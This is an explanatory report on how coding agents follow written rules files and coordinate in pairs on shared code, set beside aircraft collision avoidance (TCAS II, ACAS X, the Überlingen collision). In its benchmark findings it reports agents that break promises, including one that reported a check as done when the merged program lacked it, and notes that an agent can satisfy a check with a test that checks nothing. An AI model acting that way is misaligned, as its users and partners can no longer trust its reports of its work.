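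One written warning seemed to change how an agent worked. The rules file in the opshin repository includes a note that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. A new colleague would learn this by watching others run only the tests they need. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. This result comes from a handful of tasks and could be due to chance. Codex showed no similar reduction.

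### Two agents in one code base

In all three studies, each agent worked alone. When two agents change the same program, they also need conventions for dividing the work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent receives one feature to build and works on its own copy of the code, without seeing its partner's. The agents can send each other messages at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

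The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can work together. But the features affect the same parts of the program, so two developers who ignored each other would often make conflicting changes. The table shows how often both features worked. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model.

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents, with messages | Two agents, no messages |
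|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The messages reduced collisions between edits but made almost no difference to final success rates. Some agents used up to a fifth of their steps on them. Before automatic repair, 20% of GPT-5's pairs succeeded with messages and 14% without. Standard merging methods and a small repair model then fixed many of the collisions that messages would have prevented, and both figures rose to 28%.

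These agents also had written rules, which required them to share their approach early, with exact line numbers, and to send a final report of what they had done. The researchers added these rules one by one after seeing earlier versions fail. The rules suited deciding who edits which lines. Pairs that announced a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the others. But the instructions had no rule about parameter values, and in one failed run two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

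### Broken promises and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- Wrong expectations (42%): an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent heard exactly where its partner would insert a set of filters and then wrote code that took no account of them.
- Broken commitments (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the merged program didn't contain it.
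- Failed communication (26%): the agents did not exchange what they needed. One asked its partner which approach it preferred and never got an answer.

In most of these failures, the agents had exchanged the relevant information or made the relevant promise. Broken commitments are also hard to detect here because neither agent can see its partner's copy of the code. The researchers suggest that agents could send their partner the exact function they have written, so that the partner has something definite to build on.

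In the version of their paper for the COLM conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten. Splitting the work therefore can't fully explain the agents' failures.

The human pairs presumably relied on working habits that nobody had to spell out. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange where an agent warns its partner that adding a certain section will create a conflict. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including the first agent's part. Few teams would think to write a rule about settling a colleague's objection before continuing the work.

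### Newer agents with separate requests

CooperBench used models from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with Claude Opus 4.8, based on a scenario in which two developers independently give their agents requests that affect the same code. "Contradictory" requests change the same lines in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. "Complementary" requests produce two parts that must fit together. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests.

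| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents, free messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents, messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |

Having agents take turns recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as having them work in parallel. A rule about who goes first therefore helped more than a message channel, as it did for the diners who each preferred a different restaurant. But taking turns causes delay, and Mediratta and colleagues point out that hundreds of developers cannot all wait for one another. A team could let agents work in parallel when their jobs don't overlap and make the rest wait. For this reason, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding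 Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling.

Differences in code style that seem trivial when one agent works alone can prevent two agents' changes from merging. Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct joint design and still failed because their versions differed in variable names, quotation marks or the order in which they loaded other files. The example on the AGENTS.md website includes a rule that would settle the choice of quotation marks, "Single quotes, no semicolons".

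The researchers also gave agents the history of earlier edits, from which a human colleague might learn how the team works. When agents took turns, those that could see the history overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for those that saw only the current code. The agents that saw the history often seem to have treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task rather than learning from them.

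Like CooperBench, this benchmark paired agents running on the same model. The agents' shared training did not give them the conventions they needed, but neither benchmark shows how much worse pairs of different models would do.

### Why written rules fall short

Written rules become outdated when the code changes and the text doesn't. Suppose the route-planning team renames `export.py` to `billing_export.py`. The end-of-month rule then refers to a file that no longer exists, and no error alerts the team. A colleague who had learned the rule by watching would automatically apply it to the renamed file. The AGENTS.md website recommends treating the rules file as "living documentation", but somebody has to remember to update it.

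Rules can also conflict, especially in a large project. OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files when the format's developers wrote their website. If the file for one folder requires `distance_m` and the file for another requires `distanceMetres`, the nearest-file rule settles the style within each folder but not the name of a value that passes between them. An agent that obeys both files could write code that sends the value under one name and looks for it under the other.

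Omissions are harder to fix, because authors don't notice what they take for granted. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, suggests recording which files need special handling and what must be true before a change is complete. This prompts authors to think about gaps, but it can't remove them all. For example, "Leave `export.py` alone" doesn't specify whether an agent may fix an urgent bug in that file or change another file it depends on. The people who wrote the rule would probably agree immediately on both answers.

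Agents also follow rules unevenly. Claude Code ran opshin's full set of tests less often after the warning, but still more than twice per attempt. Khatua and colleagues found that agents often ignored instructions worded as optional, so the researchers phrased important ones as requirements. Longer files are not an easy fix because each added instruction gives the agent more to read and do. GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files.

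### Turning rules into automatic checks

Developers handle some of these problems well by having software apply the rules. A linter checks code for style errors and common mistakes without running it, and a formatter rewrites code in the required style. A team can refuse to merge any change until these tools and the tests pass. People and agents then meet the same standard, whichever model the agents run on. An outdated check is also more likely to be noticed than an outdated written rule, because it may start to block good work.

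The AGENTS.md format supports this approach. According to its website, agents will try to run the checks listed in the file and fix any failures before finishing. Such checks can easily enforce quotation mark style, import order and many naming rules, so a formatter could have prevented some of the merge failures that Mediratta and colleagues saw.

Software can also enforce some rules about dividing work. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that decides, before agents edit anything, whether their planned changes may go ahead at the same time. The system does not depend on an agent keeping a promise to stay out of certain lines.

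An agent can pass a check without following the rule behind it. A linter can reject the name `distance` and require `distance_m`, but it will accept `distance_m` for a value in kilometres. A test on a route of known length would catch that error. Similarly, if a tool requires every change to include a test, an agent can comply by adding one that checks nothing important.

Some rules depend on facts outside the repository. A program can block edits to `export.py` during the last week of the month, but it will still block them if the accounts team has finished early or a bug is costing the company money. Other rules require judgement, such as whether a new function belongs in this module, whether a name will make sense to the next reader, or when to stop and ask. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that handles this by grading agents' changes against hidden tests and a list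 of criteria from each project's maintainers, including the project's conventions. A written list makes such judgements more consistent, but someone still has to interpret it.

Checks are weakest where two pieces of work interact. When Mediratta and colleagues let a single agent use the tests for both contradictory requests, its success rate rose from 62% to 98%. When two agents each had the tests for their own request, they succeeded together only 38% of the time. Each could confirm that its own half worked, but neither had a test for the combination. A team can write that test only after someone notices that the two requests interact, and 30 changes in progress make 435 pairs. An experienced developer often notices an interaction because they have heard what a colleague is working on.

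## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Two coding agents can each finish their half of a job correctly and still produce a program that doesn't work, and two aircraft on a collision course face a similar risk. They pass safely if one climbs and the other descends, but they may still collide if both climb or both descend. This is a coordination problem with two equally good solutions, and the pilots usually have less than a minute to settle on one.

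Airliners have carried collision avoidance equipment since the early 1990s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standard, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is the established system that meets it. At least 25,000 aircraft have TCAS II, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The four manufacturers' products differ slightly but use the same logic to choose a direction and coordinate it with the other aircraft. TCAS II only advises the pilots, who normally fly the manoeuvre by hand.

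### How TCAS II settles the direction

When two aircraft with TCAS II approach each other, each system goes through the same steps:

1. Detection. About once a second, the system sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which answer automatically and give their altitude. It then divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 5/600 of an hour, or 30 seconds.
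2. Warning. Typically 20–48 seconds before the closest approach, pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre yet.
3. Choice of direction. If the danger persists, the system prepares a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots how to change or limit their vertical speed. It first checks whether the other aircraft has sent a restriction. If so, it picks the opposite direction to the other aircraft's. If not, it picks the direction that best suits the two flight paths, and prefers one in which neither aircraft has to cross the other's altitude.
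4. Message. The system sends the other aircraft a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and repeats it at least once a second for as long as the advisory lasts.
5. Tie-break. One aircraft usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so its choice stands. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory.

The receiving system records a restriction but doesn't reply to it, which avoids the endless confirmations of Rubinstein's Electronic Mail Game. The sender repeats its message, and a system that has received no message can still choose a direction based on the flight paths. EUROCONTROL says the word "coordination" is a little misleading here, because each system announces its intention and doesn't negotiate.

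Many encounters don't need this exchange. In the monitoring data that EUROCONTROL cites, only one aircraft of the pair received an advisory in 80% of cases, and both did in 16%. In the other 4%, the threat had no TCAS. But the exchange is essential when both receive advisories, since uncoordinated advice could send both aircraft in the same direction and cause a collision.

### Why the tie-break uses a number

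Suppose two aircraft with identical equipment approach head-on at the same altitude. Their data are mirror images, so any rule that uses only these data gives both the same answer. "Climb when in doubt" would send both up. "The higher aircraft climbs" would work in many encounters, but not in this one. It could also fail when the aircraft are nearly level, because small measurement errors could make each appear to be higher.

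The two aircraft could eventually separate by each choosing a direction at random and choosing again whenever they clash. Each round has a 0.5 probability of a clash, so the probability that they still haven't separated after seven rounds is 0.5⁷, or slightly under 1%. However, seven rounds at one per second would use up much of the time available, and the pilots might hear several contradictory instructions.

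Comparing addresses takes one round and always works, because one of two different numbers must be higher. Each transponder has a 24-bit address, which allows about 16.8 million values. The rule that the higher address gives way is an arbitrary convention, but no shared habit could replace the addresses, because a habit would make both aircraft do the same thing.

The method depends on someone keeping aircraft addresses unique. ICAO does this by allotting blocks of addresses to countries, which assign them to individual aircraft. When an encounter involves three or more aircraft, their systems coordinate in pairs, and each tries to find one manoeuvre that satisfies all the restrictions it has received. Such encounters produce fewer than 1% of advisories.

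### ACAS X: a new decision method with the same messages

Engineers wrote TCAS II's decision rules by hand. In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding a family of successors called ACAS X, which look up the best action in a table of numbers. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) explains that a computer produces this decision policy by solving a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next.

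The engineers assign a penalty to each undesirable event, including collisions, unnecessary advisories and reversals. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If the probability of a collision is 0.2% without an advisory and 0.01% with one, the expected penalty is 20 without the advisory and 10 + 1 = 11 with it, so the system should issue the advisory. If the probability without an advisory is only 0.05%, the expected penalty without one is 5, so the system should not issue it.

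The computer starts at the end of an encounter, where the outcome is clear, and works backwards. For each earlier situation, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty, assuming the system will act optimally from then on. In flight, ACAS X can't measure the aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, so it estimates how likely each possibility is and uses these estimates to look up an action.

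The two methods can differ on when to warn pilots, or whether to warn them at all. They remain compatible because ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, sends the same kind of restriction as TCAS II and follows the same tie-break rule. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which examined a development version, notes that the two systems have identical inputs and outputs but completely different internal logic. A TCAS II unit must receive the direction the other aircraft has ruled out, but it doesn't need the logic behind that choice.

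TCAS II uses "sensitivity levels" to set how early it issues an alert, and a level reported by another aircraft can affect this timing. ACAS Xa doesn't need these levels for its own alerts, but to remain compatible it reports level 3 to every TCAS II aircraft, which lets the older system use its own level.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes ACAS X as fully interoperable with TCAS II version 7.1. Simulations also suggest that when one or both aircraft carry ACAS Xa, usually only one will receive an advisory, as in today's encounters. But experience in service is still limited, so the case for compatibility rests more on the shared specification and simulations than on actual encounters between the two systems in European airspace. European regulators approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, and a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft carrying it would fly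 in Europe.

The designers have also prepared for aircraft that can't follow the existing protocol. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. It puts the horizontal and vertical parts of its message in separate fields, so an older system can coordinate on the vertical part alone. Aircraft with future systems will be able to announce which coordination methods they support, much as an A2A agent lists its protocol versions.

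### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS II version 7.0, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table gives the sequence of events from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

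| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | No instruction from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | The descent continues |
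| 21:35:10 | The descent continues | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The descent continues | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | The descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The two TCAS units had given compatible advice, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

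Three seconds after the advisory, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot at the controls then briefly pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Within a second or so, the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although it was approaching from the left.

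The controller didn't know about either advisory. He was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. The Boeing's crew didn't report their descent until 23 seconds after receiving the advisory, 13 seconds before the collision.

The next table shows roughly what would have happened under each combination of choices. It assumes that the Boeing would have stayed level if its crew had ignored TCAS, because the controller had not told them to change altitude.

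| | Boeing follows TCAS | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends: safe | Tupolev climbs: safe |
| Tupolev follows the controller | Both descend: collision | Tupolev descends: about 1,100 feet apart |

The Tupolev descended 1,100 feet before the collision. The controller's instruction came too late to guarantee the prescribed separation, but it would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or if both had followed TCAS. TCAS had determined which aircraft should climb, but the crews still had to coordinate on whether to obey the controller or TCAS.

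The BFU found that the regulations on TCAS from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. In *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the aviation news service FlightGlobal adds that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous procedures differently. Yet FlightGlobal also reports the BFU's conclusion that the system's design allowed only one response to an advisory, which was to follow it. The designers of TCAS had therefore relied on a convention among pilots that their rules did not clearly establish.

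The same kind of failure had happened seventeen months earlier near Yaizu, Japan. A Boeing 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS advised a climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. The two aircraft carried 677 people. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

### Changes to the rules and the software

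ICAO's rules now require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, and never to manoeuvre against it. Only more urgent dangers, such as a stall or nearby ground, take precedence. Once a pilot reports "TCAS RA", the controller must not try to change the flight path of either aircraft, and is no longer responsible for separating them until the conflict is over.

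These rules still depend on the pilot's report, because a controller who hasn't heard it may continue to give instructions. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, but ICAO has no procedures for using this information.

Engineers changed the software too. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that wasn't working, but not when the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude while both climbed or descended. Investigators found eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. An early proposed fix would have helped in only half of the cases it was meant to address, because it still let only the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal.

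Version 7.1 makes an exception to that rule. Each unit checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If one isn't, the system can reverse the advice to the aircraft that is complying, and then change the other aircraft's advice to match what its pilot is already doing. It can do this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, these limits would have allowed a reversal between 21:35:06 and 21:35:28, which might have sent the Boeing back up in time.

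The improvement doesn't require both aircraft to have the new version, so an airline gains from upgrading even if no one else has, unlike an agent that adopts the year-first date rule before its partners do. Europe still didn't require version 7.1 on all larger civil aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

Version 7.1 also replaced the ambiguous phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Pilots who heard the old phrase were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. A study of French airspace found 15 such responses to initial advisories in 2004 and 2005. Although the messages between the machines had a fixed meaning, pilots still had to interpret the machines' advice.

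### Do pilots follow the advice?

EUROCONTROL reports that pilots still don't always follow advisories. Some misread the display or misunderstand the spoken instruction, and others give priority to a controller's instructions or rely on what they can see. Advisories can also seem unnecessary, because more than two-thirds of those in Europe occur while the aircraft are still at least as far apart as air traffic rules require.

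A pilot who ignores an advisory can make the situation worse than if the aircraft had no TCAS. The pilot's system has already sent the other aircraft an instruction not to move in a particular direction, which limits the other system's options even though the pilot isn't making the expected manoeuvre. Coding agents caused similar harm when they broke promises to each other.

Automation can reduce the number of such failures. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the advised manoeuvre, although the crew can still take over. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and of A320-family aircraft had this mode enabled.

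### What AI agents could borrow

The address rule would be easy to copy. If each agent has a unique number, a published rule that the lower number goes first lets coding agents take turns without discussing the order. The same rule would also have helped the agents that both waited at Brittle Bridge.

Owners may not accept such a rule when their interests conflict. A pilot loses almost nothing by descending, but a company whose agent always gives way may lose the last hotel room every time. That company would have a reason to obtain a lower number. Agents could keep any one agent from having a permanent advantage by computing a new number for each encounter from both identifiers and the job's reference number, as long as neither owner could choose that reference.

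Restrictions are harder to transfer to coding agents. "Do not pass above" works well because an aircraft has only two options, so ruling one out leaves the right one. If a coding agent tells its partner not to use a certain design, many others remain, and most of them may be incompatible with the first agent's. The partners would need to agree on a much richer description of the work, which would raise all the problems of meaning that FIPA's ontologies were supposed to solve.

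Aviation also controls who takes part. Manufacturers must certify their equipment against a common standard, and European law generally forbids large civil aircraft to fly without it. A2A has conformance tests, but no authority can keep a non-conforming agent off the internet. Even in aviation, the protocol fails if one aircraft doesn't transmit. In 2006, a business jet and an airliner collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Both aircraft carried collision avoidance equipment, but it could not prevent the collision because the jet's transponder had stopped working. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* warns that false radio signals can deceive both TCAS and ACAS X, so the system also depends on honest transmissions.

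The lesson about human authority applies more directly. Suppose an agent has promised its partner not to edit a file, and its user then tells it to edit that file. Under the AGENTS.md rules, the user's instruction overrides the written ones, whereas a TCAS advisory overrides the controller's instruction. Either order can work, but the partner has to know which one applies. If the user can overrule the promise, the agent should tell its partner before it edits the file, and the partner needs a rule for changing its own plan.
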